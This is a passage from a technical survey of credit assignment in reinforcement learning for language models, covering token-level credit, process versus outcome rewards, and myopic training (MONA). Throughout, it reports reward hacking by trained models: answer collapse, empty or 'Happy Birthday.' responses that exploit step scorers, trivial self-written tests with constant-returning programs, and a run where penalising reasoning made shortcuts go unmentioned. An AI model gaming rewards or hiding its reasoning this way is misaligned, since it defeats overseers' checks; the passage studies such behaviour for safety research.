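| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 | Below 8.5 |

On AIME 2025, changing only 13 tokens per answer raised the base model from 5.3% to more than 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own 12.7%.

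Part of this result follows from the set-up, because exchanging tokens where two models agree changes almost nothing, so the gain has to come from the positions where they disagree. It is more surprising that so few swaps are enough and that the base model can generate the rest of the answer. Most of the swapped tokens were unremarkable. When SimpleRL or DAPO had to accept a token from the base model, it was usually a plausible continuation, but these tokens still derailed the solution often enough to matter.

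The swaps started at the beginning of each answer and stopped after a set number, and the first model then finished alone. Even the first few swaps measurably changed accuracy in both directions, which agrees with Deng and colleagues' replacement test. But Meng and colleagues did not compare these early swaps with the same number made only near the end. They say the effect occurs because small edits redirect the reasoning, "not necessarily because early tokens are inherently dominant". Accuracy kept changing gradually as they allowed more swaps, so the early swaps alone did not account for the whole gain.

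Meng and colleagues then tried to use these differences in training. They gave extra weight to tokens whose probabilities had recently changed a lot, and in separate runs to tokens whose probabilities had changed little. Over three runs each, average accuracy on three tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1% with the first weighting and 44.9% with the second. Because opposite weightings gave nearly the same improvement, the result is weak evidence about which tokens deserve the credit. The positional bonus is more informative because its two directions gave different results.

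### Dropping tokens without changing the average gradient

A bonus still requires the trainer to process every token. To save memory and time, *Not All Tokens Are Needed* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains on about half of each answer, though the reward still depends on the complete answer. Its method, NAT, divides each included token's contribution to the update by that token's chance of being included, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. Tallec and Ollivier use the same correction for random cuts in recurrent networks.

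NAT can select tokens individually or keep a prefix of random length. Keeping a prefix saves more computation, because a language model's computation at one position doesn't depend on later positions, so the trainer can skip everything after the cut. With individually selected tokens, the trainer still has to process all the text before the last one.

If the four tokens of an answer contribute −1, −1, +1 and +2 to the gradient of one weight, the full gradient is +1, so training should raise the weight. If the trainer instead keeps the first one, two, three or four tokens with equal probability, the tokens' chances of inclusion are 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Dividing each contribution by its token's chance of inclusion gives −1, −1.33, +2 and +8.

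| Tokens kept | Gradient without correction | Gradient with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −2 | −2.33 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 4 | +1 | +7.67 |
| Average | −0.75 | +1.00 |

Without the correction, the average gradient has the wrong sign, because the tokens that favour raising the weight come late and are often dropped. Always keeping only the first two tokens would be worse, giving a gradient of −2 every time. No correction can fix that, because the last two tokens are never included. The corrected version has the right average, but three of its four possible updates point the wrong way and the fourth is nearly eight times too large. NAT therefore removes the bias but adds noise. In its experiments the shortest prefix was 100 tokens, so the last token of a 1,000-token answer was included in one update in 901, with 901 times its ordinary weight.

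Sang and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen3-8B, with five runs of each. Training time excludes the time spent generating answers.

| Tokens in the update | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Peak memory (GB) | Training time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.8 | 25.7 | 20.2 | 47.7 | 312 |
| A random half, corrected | 76.8 | 24.5 | 20.7 | 47.8 | 312 |
| A random prefix, corrected | 76.4 | 23.6 | 20.1 | 39.2 | 220 |
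| Always the first half | 63.3 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 33.8 | 183 |

Random prefixes cut training time by 29% and peak memory by 18% with little loss of accuracy. On the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 25.9% to 17.0% with random prefixes. Sang and colleagues can describe the methods as equal only because the results varied so much between runs. One would expect this kind of instability from rare, very large updates.

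The fixed prefix removes direct credit from the late steps and keeps it for the early ones, the reverse of most truncation in this report. It lowered the MATH500 score by 13.5 points, so the indirect effect of training on the first halves of answers was a poor substitute for direct credit in the second halves. However, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. The model could still find the right answers, but less reliably, probably because its choices in the second half stayed too random. Entropy was consistently higher with this method, and the tests sampled answers without reducing the randomness.

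### Training the reasoning and masking the answer

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, mask only the final answer and train on the reasoning before it. They do this because their training has no correct answers to check against. Instead, the model answers each problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward according to how many of the others agree with it. A model can maximise this reward by giving the same answer to every problem, and models trained on agreement did end up doing this.

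Outcome-masked GRPO sets the direct credit of the tokens inside the answer box to zero. The reasoning and the formatting around the box still receive credit for the agreement. Training can no longer directly raise the probability of a popular number regardless of the problem, and can only reinforce reasoning that leads to the popular answer.

Training remained stable for ten passes through the data with the mask, but the collapse returned without it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average score over nine tests was 43.3% with the mask and 42.2% without it, compared with 43.9% for training on correct answers. The small gap probably understates the benefit, because Ye and colleagues scored collapsing baselines at their best point in training. Training also stayed stable with a partial mask that gave answer tokens a quarter of their usual credit, but it deteriorated slowly at half and collapsed quickly at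 three quarters.

Ye and colleagues also tracked how far the model's probabilities drifted from their original values. When they trained on majority agreement without a mask, the drift rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning. With the mask, it remained low on both, so training the reasoning had little effect on the answer tokens in this case. By contrast, Drori and colleagues report in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) that a penalty computed only on final outputs also changed the reasoning before them.

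Masking the answer and rewarding late tokens can each help, depending on the reward. Deng and colleagues checked answers against the correct ones, so repeating one number for every problem would have earned almost no reward, and strengthening the late tokens of a correct solution was safe. By contrast, a reward for agreement is easiest to exploit through the last few tokens. Ye and colleagues' results therefore give no reason to mask the answer when a reliable checker is available.

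### Reward models trained on the beginnings of responses

So far the reward has depended on the whole answer or its end, but a reward model trained on people's preferences may depend mostly on the beginning. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and cut off the later part of both. They trained small reward models on the shortened pairs and tested the models on RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs.

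| Part of each response used in training | RewardBench, overall (%) | Chat (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.85 | 80.7 | 70.4 |
| First 50% | 75.88 | 73.2 | 77.7 |
| First 40% | 76.35 | 70.4 | 81.0 |
| First 33% | 70.00 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| First 25% | 69.92 | 59.8 | 74.5 |

A reward model trained on only the first 40% of each response matched the overall score of one trained on complete responses, but a gain of almost 11 points on reasoning offset a loss of 10 points on chat. On two other datasets, the same truncation lowered the overall score from 73.9% to 71.9% in one and raised it from 66.0% to 69.7% in the other. It seems safe to conclude that the beginnings of responses contain much of what these reward models learn, but the endings may still matter.

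Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.9% against a standard competitor after training on complete responses, 25.2% after training on only the first half of each response, and 24.9% with the first 40%. With only the first quarter, its win rate was 21.1%, slightly below the 21.5% it had before this training.

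In another preference-trained model, the next-token probabilities differed most from the original model's at the start of a response and less as it went on. Qi and colleagues warn that this kind of alignment is shallow, since it can improve test scores without bringing the whole response closer to what people value. Extending the credit-assignment horizon would not fix this. If the reward hardly depends on the second half of a response, even a method that credits every token correctly gives the model little training signal there.

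## Outcome rewards and process rewards on mathematical reasoning

An outcome reward scores the finished answer, and a process reward scores individual steps of the solution. Process rewards shorten the horizon only if each step gets credit for its own score alone. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first direct comparison and found that both kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers on school mathematics. But when models were trained on answers alone, more of their correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Researchers have since found ways to score steps with fewer resources, and these have produced large gains for agents that act over many turns. However, models have also found ways to earn step scores without solving the problem.

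### The first comparison, on school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains at least one step that human annotators judged wrong. For example, one solution multiplied by 2 because "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number.

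In the most outcome-based training, the researchers gave the model five worked examples, had it write many solutions to each problem, and fine-tuned it on those with the right answer. In the most process-based training, they fine-tuned it on solutions written by people. They also trained two reward models that score a solution after every step. One predicts whether the final answer will be right. The other predicts whether the steps so far are right, and was trained on 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake. Either reward model could be used to choose among 96 solutions to a problem or to supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

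| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Right answers only | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Five examples, then the answer-trained model's scores | Answer-trained reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
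| Human solutions, then the answer-trained model's scores | Answer-trained reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then the step-trained model's scores | Step-trained reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training differed by about 1 point in final-answer error and 8 points in trace error. The trace error rates are noisy because each comes from 200 solutions and the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% trace error rate would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both annotators marked it, and 31.7% if it counted when either did.

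Training on the answer-trained model's scores reduced trace error to 5.5% without human judgements of steps. The model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step was easier for the network than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where faulty steps may lead to good outcomes more often.

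The last two rows of the table also differ in horizon. With the step-trained reward model, each step was its own episode. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there. With the answer-trained reward model, the model wrote 96 whole solutions and kept the one with the highest score. The results were almost equal when a reward model chose among many solutions. When each model gave its single most likely solution, the final-answer error was 34.4% after step-by-step training and 31.2% after training on whole solutions. The shorter horizon may have raised the error, but the step-trained reward model had also learned from far fewer solutions.

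In 2023, Lightman and colleagues collected human step labels on a larger scale and used them to train a verifier that judged candidate solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the benefit at about 8% over final-answer labels. This gain shows that step labels help a verifier recognise good solutions, but not what a generator would learn from them.

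### A lucky answer in four steps

Suppose 16 out of 64 pupils walk to school, and a model has to give the percentage. It writes:

1. The share is 16/64.
2. Cancelling the two sixes leaves 1/4.
3. A quarter is 25/100.
4. The answer is 25%.

The second step is faulty even though its result is right, because the same method would turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. Suppose a sound step scores +1 and a faulty one −1, and that two of the eight answers in the GRPO group are again correct.

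| Step | Score | Outcome reward in GRPO | Sum of scores from this step on | Own score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1.73 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 (faulty) | −1 | +1.73 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1.73 | +2 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1 |

GRPO reinforces the faulty step as strongly as the other steps. If cancelling digits usually led to wrong answers, this reinforcement would be noise that more samples would correct. But if the training problems were full of fractions like 16/64, where cancelling the 6s gives the right answer, the model would keep being rewarded for the trick and would learn it. A longer horizon could not help, because the final reward already reaches every token in full.

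Summing the scores also gives the faulty step a positive number, +1, but a sound second step would have received +3. If the model takes each of them half the time, the baseline is +2, so the advantage is −1 for the faulty step and +1 for the sound one. Crediting each step with its own score gives the same advantages, so both methods discourage the trick.

Summing process rewards keeps the full horizon, while crediting each step with only its own score cuts the horizon to a single step. This changes how the first step is rewarded. Suppose the model could begin by noticing that 64 is 4 × 16, which leaves no digits to cancel and always leads to four sound steps. With summed rewards, this opening earns +4, while writing 16/64 earns +3 on average because half of its continuations contain the faulty step. With own-step credit, both openings earn +1, so the model has no reason to prefer the one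 that avoids the faulty step.

### Human labels, fresh completions and learned scores

The most direct source of step scores is human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a scheme in which annotators mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a process reward model learns to predict the mark at the end of each step. Annotators judge the step itself, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. A true but useless statement can therefore score as well as the key idea, which is a particular problem when each step gets credit only for its own score.

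Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, measure a step's effect on the outcome instead. A language model can restart from any point in its own text, so after each step they let the current model write K fresh completions and average the rewards:

V̂(s) = (1/K) · Σₖ R(completion k from s)

The credit for a step is V̂ after the step minus V̂ before it. The model does not train on the completions, which only measure this change. With the usual setting of K = 9, a useless step that leaves the chance of success at 50% gets a credit that varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.24. These errors average out over many solutions, so the gradient is unbiased even with K = 1.

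Like the step gains for images, this immediate credit still counts later effects, because the chance of success already includes them. For the same reason, it would reward cancelling the sixes in 16/64. If six of nine completions succeed from 16/64 and all nine succeed from 1/4, the faulty step receives a credit of 9/9 − 6/9 = +0.33. Fresh completions measure how much a step helped this model on this problem, not whether the step was valid.

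Kazemnejad and colleagues changed only how PPO estimates advantages, so their comparison isolates the effect of credit assignment. On GSM8K and the harder MATH problems, VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and several other methods with both a 1.1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one. Generating the completions made each round up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the larger one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in less time because it needed fewer updates. The small model took a third of the time with 9 times fewer updates, and the larger one took two thirds of the time with 2.8 times fewer. At the same training accuracy, VinePPO also had higher test accuracy.

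PPO's weak point was its critic. The researchers estimated the true chance of success at each step from 256 completions, then checked whether the critic scored the best of five possible next steps highest. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Yet it looked well trained by the standard measure of a critic's quality, explaining 70 to 90% of the variation in rewards. Both can be true if the critic mostly learned which problems were easy, since knowing that doesn't help it choose the next step. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while VinePPO's shrank.

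Fresh completions can also supply labels for a reward model, which then scores steps without further sampling. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that such labels depend on what the model writes afterwards, so they locate the actual mistake poorly. Their method learns step scores from final answers alone, on the principle that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. The network predicts pₜ, the probability that the solution contains an error by step t, and training compares a weighted average with the final result:

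p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

A small α puts most of the weight on the highest error probability, and a large α weights all steps about equally. Using the highest probability alone failed because the network made meaningful predictions only at the last step, where its input included the whole solution, and gave a trivial value at every other step. The weighted version located errors and selected good solutions better than earlier reward models trained on final answers.

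However, the principle fails when a solution reaches the correct answer by luck. The solution with the cancelled sixes has a correct answer, so it counts as free of errors, and training lowers the error probability at its faulty step. Uesato and colleagues' 85% agreement suggests that such cases do limited damage in school mathematics. The experiments by Jia, Fang and colleagues also cover only finding errors and choosing solutions. Training a generator on these scores would push it towards solutions that exploit their weaknesses, a pressure that is absent when the set of solutions is fixed.

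### How models exploit step scores

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the R1 project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions from its report, lists the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned process reward is also prone to reward hacking and must be retrained to stay up to date. DeepSeek therefore trained R1-Zero, the first version, with rules that checked only the answer and its format. Its reasons for dropping process rewards concern the reliability of step scores and the work of maintaining them, not the credit-assignment horizon. Learned outcome rewards are also prone to hacking, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes this happening with the project's reward model for helpfulness.

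Summing step scores creates another problem because the total depends on the number of steps. If the model inserts three restatements of the problem after its first line, each worth +1, the first step's credit in the lucky solution rises from +2 to +5, which is more than the +4 for a sound four-step solution. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes crediting each step with the lowest score from that point on. The four original steps of the lucky solution then get −1, −1, +1 and +1, with or without the restatements. The horizon remains long, since a late error still counts against the first step, but a model can no longer make up for an error by adding easy steps.

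The baseline can create the opposite incentive, rewarding solutions with fewer steps. If the trainer subtracts the group's average step score, b, from the score of every step, a solution with n steps and total score S receives S − n·b. With b = 0.5, a total score of 2 becomes +1 for a two-step solution and −2 for an eight-step one. In *Stop Summation*'s experiments, a model trained with such a baseline came to write its whole solution as one very long step, leaving no intermediate steps for a process reward model to score.

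In another case the model wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The process reward model scores text as it is generated, without seeing what comes later, so it rated the harmless opening highly even though no solution followed. *Stop Summation* addressed this by adding a reward for a verified final answer. An outcome reward is hard to earn with an empty response, so the two rewards partly compensate for each other's weaknesses.

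*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same drift towards empty or nonsensical answers. It compares a reward model trained on human step labels with one trained without any. With the unsupervised model, the generator began hacking the reward much later and stayed closer to its original behaviour. The trivial hacking disappeared when the researchers retrained a supervised reward model on labels produced by the unsupervised one. This suggests that the generator had been exploiting patterns in the human labels, so more careful human labelling may not be the best protection.

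### When outcome data are enough

These experiments mix two questions: how much information a reward contains, and how well a training method uses it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study the first question mathematically. They assume that a solution's total reward is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps, and that a developer has n recorded solutions with only their totals. The developer chooses the step-reward function r̂ whose sums fit the totals best. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in predicting the expected reward J of a new policy π is then at most a constant times

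H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some state and how often the recorded solutions do.

Totals are enough even though the fitted function's errors could cancel, for example if it overrated the early steps and underrated the late ones by the same amount. The proof assumes that the future depends only on the current state, not on how the model got there. If the error before a state varied from one solution to another, the error after it could not always cancel it, and the totals would fit badly. A good fit therefore requires both errors to be nearly constant, so the prediction carries over to policies that combine the same steps differently.

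Under the theorem, the advantage of step labels is at most a factor that grows polynomially with solution length, but that factor can be large. To guarantee the same accuracy for solutions ten times as long, the bound requires 1,000 times as much data. The theorem also assumes that the recorded solutions all come from one fixed policy and that the true reward function is among the candidates.

Coverage is the hardest condition for a language model to meet. Suppose a good solution needs 20 particular choices, and the old policy made each of them half the time. If the state does not record earlier choices, the new policy makes each good choice only twice as often as the old one, so the coverage measure C is 2. In a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so the old policy reaches the last state with all the right choices only once in 2²⁰ attempts, and C is about a million. Jia,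 Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that for models that write token by token, their measure essentially becomes coverage of whole answers. The result is therefore of little use for long written solutions unless different texts can count as the same state.

Their second result is more useful for language models because it concerns which step scores are safe to add up. Many methods score a step by the expected reward after it. If the model in the earlier two-choice example always follows plan A with a, but follows plan B with b only one time in ten, the expected reward is 0.6 after A and 0.1 after B. The scores then add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for Aa and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 for Bb, so training would favour Aa even though Bb earns more. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that this kind of score can lead to a clearly worse policy, but that the advantages of any policy are safe to add up. If v is the expected reward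 before the first choice, the advantages add up to 0.6 − v for Aa and (0.1 − v) + 0.9 = 1 − v for Bb, so Bb correctly scores higher.

The guarantee applies to summed advantages. If a developer computed the advantages once and credited each choice only with its own, training would keep favouring A at the early choice (0.6 against 0.1), even after the model had learned to follow B with b. VinePPO can credit each step with only its own advantage because it measures the advantages again in every round, using the current model. As the model gets better at completing plan B, the credit for choosing B rises, provided the model still sometimes tries it. A fixed process reward model does not make this correction, so its horizon matters more.

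Outcome rewards can also be much less informative than process rewards when a model has to explore. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for learning from outcomes under suitable coverage conditions. It also constructs a two-step problem where the number of attempts needed to learn from outcome rewards grows exponentially with d, the number of reward parameters. With a reward after each step, about d² attempts are enough. Since a credit-assignment problem needs at least two steps, the difficulty does not come from the length of the task.

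### Agents that act over many turns

As of its July 2026 update, Zhang's survey covered 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, 40 of them on agents or on both agents and reasoning. It treats process reward models as one way to divide credit for an outcome. According to the survey, uniform credit works reasonably well for mathematics because a solution contains few critical decisions. But agents call tools, browse and run code over 10 to 100 turns or more, and uniform credit gives choosing the right tool the same credit as formatting the output.

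The three sources of step credit are also harder to use with agents. Whether a search query was good depends on what the search returns, so people and reward models have less information to judge it by. Fresh completions require restoring the environment, and a web page may have changed in the meantime. Records alone can fail to show even whether an action helps or hurts. For example, suppose an agent clicks the left button whenever a hidden setting is on and the right button whenever it is off, and always succeeds. Its log is consistent with the left button being either better or worse on average. Zhang therefore regards the scores of critics, judges and process reward models as predictions, not as measurements of what a step caused, unless someone has checked them against real reruns.

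Even so, step scores have helped agents a lot. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For each turn, they asked it whether the action had made progress on the task, and added the standardised probability to the usual advantage. This extra credit goes only to the action taken on that turn, so its horizon is one step. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They also tested GiGPO and GraphGPO, which already compare actions taken in the same situation across different attempts.

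| Success rate (%) | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with step scores | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with step scores | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with step scores | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

Much of the gain over GRPO probably comes from groups in which every attempt fails. In the first round, this happened in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop, so the outcomes in those groups gave no information about which actions to repeat. The step scores still distinguished opening a fridge from doing nothing. Agents trained with step scores explored new places, whereas those trained with GRPO kept returning to old ones.

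A one-step horizon did little harm here for two reasons. The outcome reward still credited every turn, so the step scores supplemented a full-horizon signal. The scores also reflected some information about later steps, because the scoring model was asked about progress and could see in the log whether the attempt had succeeded. One exception to the gains was household tasks involving two objects in familiar rooms, where adding the scores to GiGPO lowered success from 81.1% to 67.8%.

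Own-step credit can go wrong on WebShop, where an untrained agent searches competently but usually buys the wrong product, so searches score well and purchases score badly. Suppose searches average 0.7, purchases average 0.2, and the right purchase scores 0.4. If the trainer compares every action with the overall average, it discourages even the right purchase and teaches the agent to search rather than buy. Fan and colleagues noticed this in the first round, before any training, and compared purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. The agent then learned which product to buy from the step scores, and whether buying was worthwhile at all from the outcome reward.

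Fan and colleagues tested one small agent in two simulated environments, which is too little evidence to support their paper's title. They write that their extra credit can change what the agent finally learns. When they replaced the scoring model with a simple rule, the agent found actions that satisfied the rule without helping the task. Longer training may expose similar gaps in a learned score. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), a process reward model trained on 10,000 attempts gave an agent steadily rising scores, while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. One explanation that paper offers is that the agent had moved too far from the behaviour the reward model was trained on.

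### Rewarding what the model writes

Step scores apply to visible text, but Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that written reasoning need not represent a model's internal reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a case of this. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

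The penalty applied directly to the tokens in which the model discussed its shortcuts, so too short a credit-assignment horizon cannot explain the result. The model could avoid the penalty equally well by leaving out the discussion or by giving up the shortcut, and a scorer given only the text cannot distinguish the two. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

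## Short horizons by design: myopic optimisation against reward hacking

The methods in earlier sections shorten the credit-assignment horizon to save memory or reduce noise, and lose credit for distant rewards as a side effect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) removed that credit on purpose, because it can also teach a model to prepare a reward hack several steps ahead. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains each step on its own reward and on an overseer's opinion of how useful the step looks for the future. When a model wrote the tests for its own programs, ordinary training produced trivial tests and bad programs, while MONA produced better tests and programs. The protection fails if the overseer's opinion depends on actual results, and it doesn't cover everything that can change an early step.

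### Hacks that take more than one step

A single-step reward hack is one bad action that scores well, such as a chatbot's flattering answer. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps to get the high score, and no single step is enough. For example, a model can get full marks by writing an easy test and then a bad program that passes it. Writing the easy test earns little by itself, and the bad program would normally fail its tests.

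Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks harder to catch because early steps can interfere with how later ones are scored, or lead to situations that people don't understand well enough to judge. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice it, whereas MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacks that nobody would have detected.

### Three objectives

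Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action aₜ in state sₜ that maximises

r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …]

The second part credits the action with everything that follows from it. Myopic optimisation deletes that part and maximises only

r(sₜ, aₜ)

This is the same as setting γ to zero. On its own it teaches little about steps that earn nothing at once, such as reading the documentation before writing a program. MONA therefore adds a second reward:

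r(sₜ, aₜ) + approval(sₜ, aₜ)

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model. It can take a long time to decide or ask the agent for an explanation, but it must not look at what happens afterwards. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, call this "foresight-via-reward", as opposed to the "foresight-via-optimization" that ordinary training provides.

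The trainer cuts each trajectory into one-step episodes, adds the approval, and runs a normal policy-gradient update. An intermediate version counts the real rewards of the next M steps and uses approval for anything later. Unlike gradual discounting, this gives rewards within the M steps full weight and later rewards none.

Training only the late steps of image generation, as DRaFT-K does, changes the early steps only as a side effect. MONA instead trains every step but gives no step credit for its later consequences, so the overseer's judgement, rather than the eventual results, directly shapes the early steps.

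### What the theorem rules out

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about incentives using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their terms, an agent has an incentive to control something if its action affects that thing, which then affects the score used to train the action. In ordinary training, an action affects the next state and, through it, all later states and rewards. Those rewards all count towards the action's score, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them.

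In MONA, an action's score depends only on its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so its effect on later rewards does not count. An agent writing tests can gain by making them look good to the overseer, but not by making them easy to pass later.

The theorem describes incentives and does not guarantee behaviour. A step that prepares a hack may earn approval for other reasons, and training would then reinforce it. A longer horizon also does not always bring more reward. Suppose one path pays +1, −10 and +100, and another pays −1, +10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and earns 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the second (+9 against −9) and ends with −91. Lindner told Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that because of cases like this the researchers found no set of assumptions they were happy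 with that would give a strong guarantee.

### The test-writing experiment

The main experiment imitates a situation where developers cannot fully check a model's work and depend on the model for part of the evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues used short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each attempt had two steps:

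1. The agent reads the problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash gives a test 1 point if the input is valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. Its instructions do not mention whether the tests cover the whole problem.
2. The agent writes a program. The reward is the share of the agent's own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

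Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. They measured the true quality of the programs with separate, more thorough tests that they didn't use in training.

Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, with ten random seeds each. They differed only in whether the reward for the program was also credited to the tests. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the horizon and shows that scoring individual steps does not prevent hacking if the trainer still adds up the scores.

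The test score had a weight of only 0.1 relative to the program's reward, so in ordinary training a perfect set of tests was worth no more than passing one extra test out of ten. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, ignoring the length penalty.

| Tests the agent writes | Rating × 0.1 | Share passed later | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
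| Varied | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests by a wide margin, although their rating is lower. MONA slightly favours the varied ones.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. In the paper's example, the task was to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences, single letters and a string containing just a space.

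By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was often writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and its program returned the input unchanged, while the MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. Leaving out the sort saves eight characters, worth 0.016 in reward, so the length penalty probably encouraged the hack. Later in training, the ordinary agent's programs just returned a constant.

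Averaged over the ten seeds, ordinary training reached a higher measured reward, but MONA did better on the held-out tests. The paper plots these scores over training but does not list final values or the exact size of either gap. Both agents tried trivial tests during training, but only the ordinarily trained agent learned to rely on them.

### Why MONA did not write trivial tests

A trivial test can be correct, so a rater that checked only correctness would give ten copies of it full marks. Filan asked why a model trained with MONA did not learn to write trivial tests. Lindner answered that the rater probably also preferred more thorough tests, despite its instructions, and that the model had no initial tendency to write trivial ones. The researchers never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone.

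If the ratings in the table were equal, MONA would not favour either kind of test. The short horizon removed the incentive to write trivial tests, but the preference for varied ones had to come from the rater or from the model's habits. Lindner considers the imperfect rater a realistic stand-in for a person who would find ten identical tests odd but could not say exactly what was wrong with them.

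A commenter on the blog post asked whether letting the overseer choose the actions would work just as well. The researchers replied that the agent's score on the held-out tests rose during training, so it had improved on its starting point. But they acknowledged that the overseer was stronger than the agent, because only the agent was given the "bad programmer" prompt. The experiment therefore does not show that MONA can make an agent better than its overseer at writing programs.

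### The gridworld

To study longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the first box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then collect a second reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the released data. The agent hacked 91.5% of the time with ordinary PPO and never with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. When Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon in a simpler version of the training, the hack appeared once the horizon was long enough to connect blocking the camera to the later reward. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, which narrowed the range of safe horizons.

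### When approval predicts the reward too well

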